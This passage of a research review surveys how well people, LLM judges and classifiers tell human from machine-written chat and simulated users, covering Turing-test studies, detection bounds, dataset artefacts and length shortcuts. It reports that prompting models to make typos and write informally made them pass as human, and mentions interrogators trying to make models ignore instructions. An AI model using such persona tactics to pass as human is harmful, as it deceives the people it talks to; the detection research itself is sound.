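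A machine was the respondent in 395 of the 616 conversations, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the interrogators. With equal numbers of people and machines, the interrogators would have scored about 65%, the readers 63% and GPT-4o 58%. GPT-4o's main fault was calling 81% of the respondents human.

A machine respondent's success again depended on its prompt. When GPT-4o was told only to persuade the interrogator that it was human, readers judged it human 30% of the time. When it was told to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes, they judged it human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people.

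### Reddit threads and simulated customers

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, extended the idea to group discussions. They took real Reddit threads, kept the pattern of who replied to whom, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B replace every comment with one of about the same word count. They told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas. Readers saw the real and artificial threads side by side.

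The 203 readers picked the real thread in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o's threads and 56% against Llama's. Longer threads did not make the task reliably easier. Readers did best with eight comments but little better than chance with sixteen, perhaps because they got tired.

Trained annotators did no better than chance at telling one system's simulated customers from real ones. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on real customers' conversations with merchants on a mobile app. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when a simulated customer's interest rose, fell and ended up as the real customer's had. For profiles drawn from 500 sessions, annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile, and they identified the real one in 49.5% of cases.

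Inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, since the ten annotators had each spent about a year labelling AI data and had a written guide to the signs of human and machine writing. When general-purpose models such as Gemini played the customer, with no training on these conversations, accuracy on the same kind of comparison was over 98%. With fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, it was 61.8%. So TRACER supports the sceptics' view only where a developer has thousands of real conversations to train on, and is evidence against it for models used without further training.

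### The cues that judges reported

Jones and Bergen's interrogators most often said they judged by linguistic style (27% of games), such as a typo, or by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a respondent who kept avoiding questions. Many reported only a gut feeling. The most accurate verdicts tended to rest on less common reasons. Some interrogators noticed that a respondent always answered with another question, and others judged a respondent to be human for not knowing something any AI should know.

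The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who typed nonsense or tried to make the model ignore its instructions were the most accurate, but few did so, and they may simply have been better interrogators. A classifier that receives a finished transcript cannot use any of these approaches.

The readers in *Judging the Judges* gave similar explanations. Unnatural answers, a lack of personality, an odd tone, formality and perfect grammar made them suspect a machine, while an informal tone or a convincing life story made them believe a respondent was human. GPT-4o cited perfect grammar and politeness much more often than people did. Some readers in the 2024 study began by checking grammar and formality, but by the end they were suspicious of misplaced slang and too much informality. Their accuracy rose a little as they went on, though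 nobody told them which answers were right.

Bouleimen and colleagues analysed comments from the 58 readers who picked the real thread at least 80% of the time. Of these comments, 82.5% mentioned style, including excessive politeness and repetitive language (14% each). Nearly half mentioned content, such as too much agreement or too much explanation. Length drew complaints in 14%, even though the researchers had matched the word counts. Perhaps the model's comments felt long because they contained less information.

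These 58 people may not be experts. Each reader judged about six pairs, so a score of 80% means getting at least five out of six right. If all 203 readers had the same 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 51 would have reached that score by luck, which is only slightly fewer than the 58 who did.

Chen and colleagues asked annotators to choose from a list of reasons for thinking a customer was not human. The table shows the most common reasons and the share of conversations labelled with each.

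| Reason | Gemini | Fine-tuned only | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos, fillers or other imperfections | 96.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Structure too neat | 43.4% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 9.6% | 1.4% |

Excessive politeness, which most people would list among the main signs of LLM writing, appeared in only 0.4% of Gemini's conversations. Fine-tuning alone removed most of the imperfection and information cues but changed cooperativeness much less. Cooperativeness might therefore be a useful cue for detecting TRACER, but the table covers only simulated customers, and some real ones are surely cooperative too.

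Simple classifiers use most of these cues, and a prompt can change many of them. People who look for lowercase, slang and typos are easy to fool because a developer can tell the model to use all three.

### Why people can fail where a classifier succeeds

A judge's mistakes can help identify the human. In the five-minute games, reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 with the persona would have identified the real person 73% of the time. As with the laid-back student in *Inverse Turing Bench*, interrogators seem to have had the labels backwards, and they could not find out because they received no feedback after each game. Training a classifier on labelled examples provides that feedback.

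Rathi and colleagues used a small language model to compare the probability of each of the respondent's messages with that of slightly altered versions. Machine-written messages tend to be more probable than the altered versions, a property called curvature. With a single threshold on this measure, they classified 69% of the 500 transcripts correctly, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators, 48.6% for the student readers and 36.4% for GPT-4. The 69% is probably a little high, because they chose the threshold on the same transcripts that they scored. A simpler measure, the average probability of the messages, gave 62% overall but only 47.2% on the best GPT-4 respondent.

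Trained classifiers have done better than this on chat, sometimes on the same conversations that fooled people. TRACER's customers can't be called undetectable until a trained classifier has been tested on them, because the evolved personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* fooled human raters more completely than they fooled the random forest. A classifier can detect a small excess of agreeable answers across thousands of conversations, which an annotator looking at only two can't do.

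Still, a gap between people and classifiers does not make the classifier reliable enough to use. The sceptics are right about the 69% detector, which Rathi and colleagues themselves considered impractical where false positives would harm real users.

Some people are also much better than others at spotting LLM-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, had annotators read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a person or a model had written each one. Those who often used LLMs for writing did very well without special training, and a majority vote among five of them got only one article wrong. They relied heavily on words that models overuse, but they also noticed formality, lack of originality and unclear writing. Annotators who rarely used such tools were close to chance.

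This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can recognise machine writing, but it may not apply to chat. An article gives the reader far more text than a message, and these articles were not written to sound like a bored teenager. In Jones and Bergen's tests, neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent chatbot use predicted who would identify the human, and *Judging the Judges* found the same for readers of transcripts. Those surveys did not single out people who use LLMs for writing, so a few skilled judges could have gone unnoticed. It is also possible that frequent users know an assistant's default style very well, but the persona prompt had removed it.

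### A ceiling on every detector

Better classifiers or better readers would not help if human and machine messages were nearly the same. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a bound on AUROC. It depends only on the total variation distance, TV, between the two sources:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the limit mentioned earlier, that the share of machine texts a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate, x, by at most TV. That share is therefore at most x + TV, and it cannot be more than 1.

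AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against x. The largest possible area has two parts:

- While x runs from 0 to 1 − TV, the limit rises in a straight line from TV to 1. The area under it is a trapezoid of width 1 − TV and average height (1 + TV)/2, which comes to (1 − TV²)/2.
- For the remaining values of x, the limit stays at 1. This adds a rectangle of width TV and height 1, with area TV.

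The bound is the sum of the areas of the trapezoid and the rectangle. When TV = 0.3, the trapezoid's area is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 and the rectangle's is 0.3, so no detector can have an AUROC above 0.755. When TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.595, which is barely better than guessing.

Even the best detector may fall short of the limit. In the earlier example with terse, neutral and formal messages, TV was 0.4, so the limit on AUROC is 0.82, but a detector that knew all the probabilities would reach only 0.74.

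Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as language models get better at imitating people, the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text will shrink and every detector's performance will fall towards chance. The mathematics is correct, and no new feature or larger classifier can get round it. But it doesn't establish what TV is for any real pair of sources, or that TV has to shrink. A model can become more capable without writing more like a person. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, for example, larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

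Measured results can also be put into the bound to find how small TV could be. Solving it for TV gives

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

The lowest AUROC in the customer-service tests of *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* was 0.940, for GPT-5.4-Mini as an airline customer, which implies a TV of at least 0.65. The AUROC of 0.982 for Qwen3-Next-80B as a retail customer implies a TV of at least 0.81. The test sets were small, so the second decimal place means little, but both bounds are well above 0.3. OpenAI's true and false positive rates of 26% and 9% only show that TV was at least 0.17 on its challenge set. They don't show whether the texts were hard to tell apart or the classifier was weak.

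TV also changes with the persona prompt, the group of people used for comparison, and what counts as one text. A whole conversation usually gives a larger value than a single message because it contains more evidence. Some overlap is unavoidable in single messages, but it limits detection less than one might expect. Of the messages from people who played customers, 29% had three words or fewer. If a model sent exactly the same short messages equally often, and its longer messages never matched anything a person would write, TV would be 0.71 and the best possible AUROC would be 0.96. For the best possible AUROC to drop to 0.755, the model would have to match people on 70% of everything they send.

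## The view that classifiers learn how the data were made

A large distance between two sets of messages may come from something other than authorship. Researchers usually take the human messages from one place and generate the model's messages separately, so the two sets may also differ in topic, platform, instructions or length limit. A classifier can use any of these differences, and its accuracy will look just as good as if it had detected authorship.

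*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) calls this view the "dataset artefact hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, many detectors tell particular collections of text apart but do not reliably recognise machine authorship. An artefact here is a difference that comes from how researchers gathered or generated the texts. Someone who holds this view can accept every accuracy reported so far and still dispute what those accuracies measure.

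### Length as a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a classifier relies on an easy cue that works on the training and test data but not elsewhere. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a paragraph about a late parcel and takes the human messages from a help desk where people typed one line. A rule that labels everything over 25 words "model" would be almost perfect on this data, including a test set drawn from the same files, but it would mislabel one-line messages written by the model.

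In *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023) collected human reviews and had ChatGPT write reviews from two kinds of prompt. One kind asked for 50, 100 or 200 words. The other set no length, and ChatGPT then wrote much longer reviews than people did. They trained RoBERTa, an encoder of the BERT family, on each version. RoBERTa tended to label short ChatGPT reviews "human" when it was trained on the version without set lengths, and made far fewer of these mistakes when trained on the other. ChatGPT wrote the reviews in both versions, so the difference came from the length instruction in the prompt.

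An invented example shows how a shortcut can raise test accuracy and make the classifier worse. Give each text two measurements: x₁, a real mark of authorship, and x₂, its length. Both vary independently around their averages, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Human texts average 0 on both. The model's texts average 2 on x₁ and, because nobody set a length, 4 on x₂. With equal numbers of both, the best classifier labels a text "model" when

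2x₁ + 4x₂ > 10

The classifier gives length twice the weight of the real mark, and it is right 98.7% of the time on texts from the same source. If the model now writes at human length, its texts average 4 on the left-hand side, and the classifier catches 9% of them. If the researcher had matched the lengths before training, the classifier would have ignored x₂ and checked whether x₁ was above 1, and it would have been right 84% of the time, whatever the length.

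Xu and colleagues prove a related result for a two-dimensional model like this one. The further the collected LLM texts lie from the human texts, the more LLM text of other kinds the classifier is likely to miss. The proof assumes we already know which direction is irrelevant, and finding that out is often the hard part in practice.

Other parts of the prompt can matter as much as length. Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ChatGPT's answers to plain questions, then tested it on answers to questions with "Explain like I am five" added. The F1 score, which is lowered by both missed model texts and false alarms, was 0.64. Since the classifier made almost no mistakes on human answers, it must have caught only about 47% of ChatGPT's. Training on the "five-year-old" answers and testing on the plain ones gave an F1 of 0.89, or about 80% caught. The simpler answers were closer to the human ones,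 so the classifier probably had to rely on cues that held for both prompts.

Length is an artefact only when the researcher, rather than the model, chose it. Baidya and colleagues call length "a spurious, non-linguistic shortcut", but excess length is a real fault in a user simulator.

### Telling one group of people from another

If collections differ for reasons other than authorship, a classifier should be able to separate two collections that were both written by people. Suh and Chang (2026) tested this in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, using only the users' messages from seven public datasets of chatbot conversations.

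Suh and Chang's main comparison used three of the datasets. WildChat contains conversations from people who used a free chatbot service and agreed to share them. LMSYS-Chat comes from a demonstration site and a site where visitors compare models, and ShareChat contains conversations that users of commercial chatbots had made public. Suh and Chang used the language model Qwen2.5-7B, without training it further, to convert each conversation into numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which dataset the conversation came from. They had 40,000 training conversations from each dataset.

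| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All user messages | 72.5% |
| All user messages, in lowercase | 71.9% |
| First user message only | 68.8% |
| Number of turns and number of words | 38.8% |
| Number of turns only | 36.4% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

A classifier whose task did not involve distinguishing people from machines was right more than twice as often as chance. Length contributed very little to its accuracy. Matching human and model messages on word count therefore removes only one of many possible artefacts.

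Before this test, Suh and Chang removed obvious giveaways. In LMSYS-Chat, 28% of conversations contained placeholders for names, and half of the ShareChat conversations contained tags that replaced private details or links. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when they restored these markers. In a detection study, such placeholders might appear only in the human messages, because people invented by a model don't need to be anonymised. A classifier could then use the placeholders to tell which messages were human.

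Suh and Chang also matched pairs of datasets on what users wanted, what they talked about, how later requests followed from earlier ones, and average length. Accuracy at telling WildChat from LMSYS-Chat fell only from 78.7% to 74.9%. For two other pairs it fell from 86.2% to 83.2% and from 83.4% to 77.4%. The matching equalised only the average length, not the full distribution, so a little length information may have remained, but it can't explain accuracies this high.

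These figures give a baseline for judging simulators. If a model copied LMSYS-Chat users perfectly, a researcher who compared its messages with those of WildChat users would get an accuracy of 78.7% and might conclude that the model wrote unlike a person. Even two releases of WildChat, which differ mainly in when people used the service and which models they used, could be told apart with 62.8% accuracy. For the best simulator of single customer messages mentioned earlier, classifiers told its messages from real ones with 63.6% accuracy. The two tests used different classifiers and amounts of text, but a classifier can reach about 63% even when people wrote all the messages.

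The imagined case is close to current practice, because developers do train simulators on these datasets. Suh and Chang trained one simulator on each dataset, gave pairs of simulators the same goals and had them talk to the same chatbot. A classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified which dataset a simulator was trained on 59% to 75% of the time, depending on the pair. If the simulator's training data and the human comparison group come from different sources, the test also measures the difference between those sources.

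This evidence shows that such differences are common, large enough to matter, and hard to remove by matching on a few categories. It doesn't prove that any particular classifier relied on those differences to tell human text from model text.

### Taking length away

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measured how much a successful classifier depended on length. They compared about 5,000 human texts with about 40,000 texts from eight language models. The texts were Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, abstracts of scientific papers, and answers and stories from Reddit. A logistic regression with 14 features, including the numbers of words and sentences, was right 91.74% of the time.

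The length of the model texts was partly the researchers' choice. Some of the prompts asked for "at least 250 words" or "approximately 300 words", and the software stopped every text at 1,024 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. Shan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three kinds of control:

| Control | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.74% |
| Leave out the word and sentence counts | 90.98% |
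| Use only the shortest quarter of texts | 92.96% |
| Use only the second quarter | 93.65% |
| Use only the third quarter | 90.22% |
| Use only the longest quarter | 95.27% |
| Drop the longest 10% of each model's texts and of the human texts | 91.64% |

The 1,024-token limit could have left a trace in the data, such as many model texts that stop in mid-sentence. Dropping the longest texts tests for this, and the classifier apparently didn't need any such trace.

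Leaving out the two counts only partly controls for length, because other features also contain information about it. Entropy, for example, measures how evenly a text's words are distributed. If p is each distinct word's share of the text, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. In a text that never repeats a word, this equals log₂ of the number of words, so eight words give 3 bits and 32 give 5. Lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total, tends to fall as a text gets longer and common words repeat. A classifier with both features can estimate length without a word count.

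The test within quarters controls for length better, since texts in the same quarter have more similar lengths. Lexical diversity was still the most important feature in all four quarters, and was on average two standard deviations higher in the model texts than in the human texts. It also ranked among the five most important features in 13 of 14 versions of the test, which covered all texts together, each kind of writing and each model. An accident in one collection would be unlikely to recur this often, so these results are evidence against the view that classifiers learn only artefacts.

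Shan and colleagues note that their texts are mostly long and that their findings may not apply to conversation. In an eight-word message hardly any word repeats, so lexical diversity is close to 1 for people and models alike, and entropy measures little more than word count. Once short messages are matched on length, a classifier would get almost no information from either feature and would need others, such as punctuation or word choice. Accuracy also varied widely by model, from 99.1% for texts by Qwen2.5-7B to 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test, it was 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

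*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a stricter control. The prompt asks the model for a set number of words, and the researchers then cut the longer text in each human and model pair to the same number of tokens as the shorter one. This removes the difference in length but can create a new artefact. If one side usually writes more, more of its texts will stop mid-sentence, and a classifier can learn to look for missing endings. The problem would be worst in chat. If a person typed "order 4471", the cut would reduce a model's polite request to its first few words.

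### Comparing a message with its own rewrite

Controlling for length doesn't control for topic. The most direct way to hold the topic fixed is to have a model rewrite a real message and then test whether a classifier can identify the version the person wrote. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) did this with messages from WildChat. Its system gives a model a detailed persona, including typing habits such as capitalisation, abbreviations and emoji, and tells it to rewrite the user's message in that voice without changing the request.

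A fine-tuned encoder, XLM-R, distinguished real messages from their persona rewrites with 84.6% accuracy. When the LLM paraphrased the message without a persona, accuracy was 75.9%. A classifier that used only style features reached 68.2%.

Each rewrite started from a real message on the same platform, so neither topic nor platform can explain these results. Trained classifiers seem able to detect a model's wording even when the model has only paraphrased someone. People had much more trouble in a small multilingual study, where raters separated persona rewrites from real WildChat messages with 55% accuracy. Four LLM judges scored between 50.5% and 57.4%.

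The nine-point gap between 84.6% and 75.9% is harder to attribute to authorship, because a model wrote both kinds of rewrite and the main difference was the persona in the instructions. Doan and colleagues found that their persona rewrites contained greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real messages did. A classifier could learn this excess, but it comes from the researchers' prompt, and a different prompt could remove it. Doan and colleagues recommend limiting each message to two such markers.

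Length may also have helped. For personas who write long messages, the typical rewrite was 1.56 times as long as the original, while for personas who write short or medium messages, the length hardly changed. Some rewrites also changed the content. An LLM judge found that 18.5% of the rewritten messages in the whole collection, which also includes rewrites of synthetic prompts, added something to the request.

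A second experiment separated typing habits from topic more clearly. Doan and colleagues took synthetic user messages from two datasets, UltraChat and Nemotron, and compared them with real WildChat messages before and after a persona rewrite:

| | Synthetic messages | After rewriting | Real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with a lowercase letter | 0.5% | 43% | 27% |
| Lack final punctuation | 3% | 47% | 55% |
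| Accuracy of the style classifier | 91.3% | 76.2% | |

The style classifier lost 15 points after rewriting changed how the messages were typed but left the requests mostly unchanged. Fine-tuned encoders could still separate the rewritten messages from the real ones, which Doan and colleagues attribute to the synthetic messages asking about different topics. An encoder that reads the raw text can therefore score well by detecting topic rather than how models write. A classifier that only counts style features is less sensitive to differences in topic, but at least as sensitive to differences in length.

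Rewriting is also easier for a model than playing a user from the start, because the person has already decided what to ask and how much to reveal. A simulator has to make those choices itself, and one of the most common faults annotators found in simulated customers was giving away too much information at once. The 75.9% therefore measures a difference in wording, and a simulator that writes its own messages may be easier to detect.

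### Human drafts that a model has edited

Many people write a message themselves and then ask a model to improve it. If models had one recognisable style, their edits should move human text towards it. Shan and colleagues checked this by having three models edit 1,000 human texts with 31 instructions, such as to fix the grammar, make the text friendlier or use fewer words.

Generated texts had higher lexical diversity and entropy than human ones. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly and lowered entropy slightly, but the effect on entropy depended on the instruction. Entropy rose when the model added detail and fell when it made the text more concise. Word count changed in much the same way, so length probably explains part of this effect too. Shan and colleagues name a fall in lexical density, the share of words that carry content, as the main sign of editing. That claim is doubtful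 because their own breakdown shows a rise for seven of the eight types of edit.

With the 14 features, a logistic regression separated generated from human texts with an AUROC of 0.97 and generated from edited texts with 0.98, but edited from human texts with only 0.80. When classifying texts into all three classes, it labelled 32% of edited texts as human and only 5.5% as generated. EditLens, a detector trained to recognise editing, separated edited from human texts with an AUROC of 0.97 in its stronger version. So editing does leave traces, but they differ in kind, not just in strength, from the pattern in generated text.

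Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the effect of rewriting from the effect of who wrote the original. They began with 1,800 human texts and had four small language models produce three further versions of each: a new text for the same item, a rewrite of the human text, and a rewrite of the model's own text. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts. Two detectors that measure how predictable a text is caught these shares:

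| Detector | Model text | Model text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Most of the loss in detection came when a person had written the original. If rewriting alone hid the signs, rewrites of human text and of model text would have been about equally hard to catch. Perrone and Romano don't attribute the whole gap to authorship, because a model may also change human text by a different amount than it changes its own.

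In these tests, a detector worked best on the kind of text it was built for. The two detectors that worked well on directly generated text missed most of the edited human text, which EditLens recognised. Text can be "written by a model" in several ways, and high accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

### What remains of the length cue

Length is still a valid cue when people and a model have the same tasks and the model chooses how much to write, as the default simulators did in the customer-service tests. Even then, the size of the length gap is specific to the model and prompt.

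Length is not a reliable general sign of machine authorship. A user can set it with a few words in the prompt, and the RoBERTa classifier that had learned to rely on it missed short ChatGPT reviews. Shan and colleagues instead tested whether a classifier of long texts needs length at all, and theirs lost less than one percentage point without the word and sentence counts. They did not test how well length works alone, so a chat moderator cannot use their result to judge how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from length.

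### A test that would rule the artefact out

A sound test would give people and models the same tasks and instructions, in the same chat window, with the same length limit, if any. The researcher would recruit people from at least two sources and collect model messages for each group's tasks, so that every source supplied equal numbers of human and model messages. In the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat example, a classifier that had learned only to recognise the source would then be right 50% of the time instead of 78.7%.

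The researcher should have the model write under several prompts, then test the classifier on messages from prompts, tasks and people left out of its training data. Otherwise the test would miss failures like the one on the "five-year-old" answers. The human and LLM messages need the same cleaning, so that placeholders or unusual quotation marks don't reveal which are which.

Four scores on the same test messages would then show where the accuracy comes from:

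- **Word count alone.** If this comes close to the full classifier, length could account for most of the result.
- **The full classifier at natural lengths.** This is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to catch a simulator that writes too much.
- **The full classifier within narrow bands of length.** Whatever remains above 50% needs an explanation other than length. Comparing whole messages of similar length avoids the unfinished sentences that cutting produces.
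- **One random half of the human messages against the other.** A classifier trained on this split should score about 50%. A clearly higher score would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as the same messages appearing in both training and test data.

Adding the four versions used by Perrone and Romano would show whether the classifier responds only to a model's wording or also to its choice of content.

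The narrow length bands would be the hardest part to fill in chat, because people who played customers often sent three words or fewer and GPT-4o almost never did. A researcher would have to either generate a very large number of messages to find enough short ones or ask the model for short ones. That request would become part of how the data were made, so it would have to vary across prompts like every other instruction.

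## How much text a classifier needs

A customer may send ten messages in a support chat. A classifier that reads the whole chat can often identify whether a human or an LLM wrote them, even if it does little better than guessing on each message alone. Veyret and colleagues at the French telecoms company Orange measured this difference on real technical support chats.

### Support chats at Orange

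The researchers had 97,419 chats between customers and human advisers, averaging 20 turns each, so about ten turns per chat came from the customer. GPT-4o-mini read each chat and described both roles. One customer, for example, has a TV decoder that won't turn on and has already checked the cables. The researchers then fine-tuned six small models, with between 135 million and about a billion parameters, to play customer and adviser from these descriptions. They also had GPT-4o-mini play the roles without fine-tuning.

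In the single-turn test, a simulator received a real chat up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. In the whole-conversation test, one model wrote both sides of the entire conversation. The same two classifiers, a logistic regression on word and phrase counts and a fine-tuned encoder, then classified the text as simulated or real.

| Simulator | Single turns, word counts | Single turns, encoder | Whole conversations, word counts | Whole conversations, encoder |
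|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 60.6% | 63.6% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 73.7% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.2% | 80.0% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B base | 79.2% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 81.7% | 88.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 83.5% | 88.9% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.4% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Typos and informal spelling seem to explain little of this. When the researchers first had a model translate everything into polite English, the word-count classifier lost only about two percentage points on average. It must have relied mostly on what the customers said, or on phrasing that the translation preserved.

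GPT-4o-mini's perfect scores may simply come from odd wording left in the real chats when Orange replaced customers' names and addresses. The fine-tuned models could learn to copy this wording, but GPT-4o-mini wasn't trained on it.

Sixteen volunteers from the company also compared pairs of whole conversations and chose the one that seemed more authentic, or called it a draw. The researchers used the 333 votes to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Real conversations scored 1111, Qwen Instruct 1103, Llama 992, Gemma 947 and GPT-4o-mini 845. On the usual Elo scale, the 8-point gap between real conversations and Qwen Instruct's means the real one would win about 51% of the time.

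The volunteers could barely tell Qwen Instruct's conversations from real ones, while both classifiers were right more than 97% of the time. But five kinds of conversation make ten pairings, with only about 33 votes for each, so the vote could easily have missed a true preference of 60% for the real chats. The classifiers also learned from thousands of labelled conversations, while the volunteers had three real examples. Veyret and colleagues suggest that the simulated chats may be unrealistic only as a set, but they don't rule out that the classifiers used irrelevant features.

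### How weak evidence adds up

Simple arithmetic explains part of the jump in accuracy from single turns to whole conversations. Suppose a classifier gives every message a score, and the scores of human and model messages follow two bell curves of the same width. Let d be half the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The best accuracy on one message is then Φ(d), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. An accuracy of 60.6% corresponds to d = 0.27.

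Now add up the scores of n independent messages from the same writer. The distance between the averages grows n times, but the random variation grows only √n times, because high and low scores partly cancel. This gives

accuracy over n messages = Φ(d√n)

For ten messages, d√n is 0.27 × 3.16 = 0.85, and the accuracy is 80%. (A majority vote over the ten labels would reach only 75%, because it ignores how confident the classifier was about each message.)

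The word-count classifier reached 95.9% accuracy on Gemma's conversations. It would have needed about 42 messages to reach that accuracy if each message were independent evidence. For each of the other six simulators, the formula predicts at least 97%, and the measured accuracies are between 97.5% and 100%. Only Gemma's result clearly differs from the prediction, but the other accuracies are too close to 100% to test the formula well.

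The assumption that messages are independent was also optimistic. A customer who leaves out full stops once will probably do it again, so later messages partly repeat the evidence of earlier ones. If the scores of any two messages had a correlation of 0.2, ten messages would provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, and the predicted accuracy would fall from 80% to 69%.

One reason for Gemma's higher figure is that Gemma also wrote the adviser's side. When Qwen Instruct played the customer and GPT-4o-mini the adviser, both classifiers were right every time. Veyret and colleagues did not test adviser messages separately, but these would not have to differ much from human ones to raise accuracy substantially. If a classifier could identify customer messages individually with 60.6% accuracy and adviser messages with 68%, ten of each would together give 95.9%.

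Another likely reason is that a simulator builds on its own earlier text. In the single-turn test, every message follows a real chat, so a mistake can't affect later messages. In a full simulation, an odd message becomes part of the conversation that the model continues. Gemma seems prone to this problem, although a developer who had tested only single turns would have chosen it. An LLM judge rated how closely the simulated conversations resembled the real chats behind them, and gave Gemma 3.1 out of 5 and Qwen Instruct 3.8. The volunteers also found Gemma's conversations less realistic than Qwen Instruct's or Llama's.

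Some faults, most obviously repetition, hardly appear in a single message. Only 14% of the phrases in the smallest SmolLM2 model's conversations were distinct, compared with 67% in real conversations.

### How many messages are enough

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* works out how many independent texts a detector needs. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of single human and model texts. Then there is some set of texts, A, for which the model's probability of producing a text in A is δ higher than the human probability. A detector can measure the share of n texts that fall in A and check whether it is closer to the model's probability or the human one.

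The detector makes a mistake only if the observed share is off by at least δ/2. For independent texts, the Chernoff bound limits the chance of that to e^(−nδ²/2). The number of texts needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to 1/δ², so if the difference between people and the model halves, the detector needs about four times as many texts.

Suppose LLM-written and human messages differ only in how often they contain a greeting. The table shows how many independent messages a detector would then need to be right 95% of the time.

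| Human messages with a greeting | Model messages with a greeting | δ | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 15 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.2 | 65 |
| 45% | 55% | 0.1 | about 270 |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.05 | about 1,080 |

Pooling many messages from one source is the best answer to the pessimistic bound on AUROC described earlier. When δ is 0.1, no detector can do much better than guessing on one message, but a platform with several hundred posts from one account could still identify the source reliably. A support chat with ten customer messages is long enough only when each message differs a lot from what a person would write.

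The result assumes that one source wrote all the texts, so it doesn't cover someone who writes half their posts and has a model write the rest. A second theorem in the paper allows each text to depend on earlier ones, and the number of texts required then rises with the strength of that dependence. In the extreme case, a customer who answers "ok" ten times provides hardly more evidence than one who answers once.

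The paper also reports that a logistic regression on word counts reached an AUROC of 73% with one text and 97% with two from the same source. That improvement looks too large, because under the bell-curve model above, a second independent text should raise 73% only to about 81%. The excess may come from how the texts were paired. A thousand texts can form hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the same text could then appear in both training and test pairs.

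### Single sentences and whole reviews

An LLM judge was also less accurate with less text. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had a model write 10,000 student reviews of university courses, typically about 120 words long. The judge told real reviews from synthetic ones with 93% accuracy, but only 60% when it saw one sentence at a time.

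The judge labelled 63% of the synthetic sentences as real. If half the sentences were real, it must have labelled about 83% of the real ones correctly, so it was strongly biased towards answering "real". A better threshold would have raised its accuracy only to about 62%.

Aperstein and Apartsin conclude that a weak signal in each sentence accumulates over the review. By the formula, going from 62% to 93% this way would take about 23 independent sentences, which in a 120-word review would average five words each. The judge probably also used patterns that run through the whole review.

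One such pattern could be a stylistic habit. The researchers revised the generator's instructions after each round of judging, and in later versions they told it to avoid neat contrasts and balanced lists of praise and complaints. A review stands out if every sentence has the same shape as "the project was hard but fair", even though one such sentence is unremarkable.

Mixing topics does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers combined real sentences into reviews that covered just as many topics, the judge still labeled them real.

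### A detector that reads the chat round by round

So far, longer text has given classifiers more of the same kind of evidence. A chat also shows how one person responds to another, and two recent detectors try to use that information.

*Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting* (Zhou and Rui, 2026) presents a network that classifies the second speaker in a conversation as a person or an LLM. The network reads one round at a time, where a round is a message from the first speaker and the reply to it. It processes the two messages separately, relates them to each other, and combines the result with a summary of the earlier rounds. After each round, it gives a provisional classification and updates the summary for the next one.

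The researchers randomly removed some of the first speaker's messages during training so that the network would rely more on the replies. This raised accuracy on GPT-4o's conversations from 93.3% to 98.2%. In the main comparison, the detector scored 98.14%.

Zhou and Rui also trained a separate version for each number of rounds. The last column shows the formula's prediction if every round adds independent evidence as strong as a single round's.

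| Rounds | Measured accuracy | Predicted from one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | |
| 2 | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

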